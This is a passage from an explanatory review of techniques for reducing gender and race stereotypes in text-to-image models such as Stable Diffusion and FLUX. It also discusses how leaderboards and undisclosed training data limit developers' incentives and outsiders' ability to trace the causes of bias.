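*Fair Diffusion* steers each picture towards a randomly chosen group as the model generates it, without changing the training data or the network. In Nizam and Davis's tests, it brought skin types closer to equal shares on average, but not in low-status jobs. This fits the finding that models can usually draw the people they leave out. The stereotype is mostly in what they draw by default, so a total lack of female engineers in the training data can't explain it. The method needs extra computation for every picture, and *LightFair* argues that such methods can bring in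 biases from the outside programs they rely on.

In 2023, Shen and colleagues took a different approach, fairness fine-tuning, which trains the model towards a chosen distribution of people so that it no longer needs steering for each picture. *LightFair* says this kind of training takes a lot of computation, because the software has to trace each correction back through many connected parts of the model. Changing so many parameters can also reduce picture quality.

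*LightFair* retrains only the text encoder. It moves the encoded word "CEO" until it is equally far from the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman. To protect image quality, it uses the altered encoder only in the later steps of generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *LightFair* reports better results than earlier methods with a quarter of the training resources and almost no extra time per picture.

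This supports the idea that the encoder matters, but the bias may not originate there, because the move could also offset a bias in the image network. Altering the encoder also seems not to be enough, since Plitsis and colleagues, in their search, found neutral-sounding prompts for which a model with a retrained encoder still drew mostly men.

*Embedding Arithmetic* avoids retraining. For each picture, it draws a gender or race at random from a distribution the user chooses, then adds the matching set of numbers to the encoded prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, it changes only the CLIP encoding, not the T5 encoding. The researchers argue that CLIP's summary of the whole prompt carries most of the demographic information. Like *Fair Diffusion*, this method sets the demographic mix from outside the model and leaves the model's default unchanged.

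Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, changed the training reward to score a set of pictures from the same prompt, rather than each picture separately as in ordinary training. The reward gives every picture a score for each group, takes the highest score for each group across the set, and adds these up. In a simplified case with two genders and scores of 0 or 1, four pictures of men get one point, while three of men and one of a woman get two.

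Two men and two women would also earn only two points, so the reward depends on whether each group appears, not on equal shares. It still favours balance on average. If a model draws women 5% of the time, a set of four has about a 19% chance of including both genders. At 30% the chance is 75%, and at 50% it peaks at 88%. The reward therefore pushes hardest on the most lopsided prompts and only weakly as a model approaches an even split.

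On prompts the models hadn't trained on, the researchers' Fairness Score rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev, depending on which of three programs evaluated the pictures. Picture quality and agreement with the prompt held up. Of these repairs, this one is the most informative about why stereotypes survive retraining. The models kept what they had learned from skewed data, but their pictures became more varied once training penalized lopsided sets, which ordinary training does not do.

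Mannering and colleagues instead tried to repair the reward models by adjusting each score to depend less on how attractive the face was. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and one model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested finished pictures, so the result doesn't show how a generator tuned on the adjusted scores would behave.

OpenAI's reweighting is the only one of these repairs that a developer has said it used in preparing a released model. The code for *LightFair* and for Onoda and colleagues' method is public, but it isn't known whether any company uses either one. Cost alone is unlikely to keep developers from using *LightFair*, since they already spend far more on training and tuning.

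### What developers are judged on

A company may have little reason to adopt such a repair, because the best-known rankings don't measure what it improves. On the leaderboard LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees one picture from each of two models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a chess-style rating. Mannering and colleagues note that organisations often cite such rankings as evidence that their models are among the best, and that most of the open models on LMArena's list have had some tuning on human preferences.

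This kind of vote can hardly detect a stereotype, because a voter who sees one picture of a male judge can't tell that the model always draws judges as men. That model would do as well as one that draws men half the time, as long as the pictures are equally good. The voting may even reward some biases. Mannering and colleagues used their survey to simulate 10,000 contests between attractive generated faces and less attractive real photographs, and the generated faces finished about 124 rating points ahead. When the real faces were more attractive, the generated faces led by only about 12 points.

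Developers do fix faults they decide to measure. Stable Diffusion produced unsafe pictures less often over three versions, and OpenAI corrected the unexpected side effect of its filters after measuring it. But OpenAI's 2026 system cards report no demographic results.

The causes are harder to find when companies keep their training data secret. For the early versions of Stable Diffusion, researchers could search the training captions for mechanics and count how many were women. Stability AI describes the training data for 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", so nobody outside the company can repeat the work of Seshadri and colleagues on that version. OpenAI and Midjourney have never allowed such work on their models.

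Stable Diffusion XL began to produce Asian faces for "poor person" and "illegal person", and the cause is uncertain. Wu and colleagues speculate that the new version's training data included more pictures related to Asia, some of them stereotyped. This is plausible, since web data clearly shape such associations. But XL also had a much larger image network and a different text encoder, and Stability AI may have filtered or tuned it in ways it hasn't described.

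Alvero and colleagues compared generators released between 2022 and 2026, but they also couldn't tell which change had altered the faces, because each release changed the data, tuning, filtering and architecture together. A company could find out by training two copies of a model that differ in only one respect, as OpenAI did with its filters. Outsiders can do this only if they can download both the model and its data, and companies seldom release both for the newest versions.
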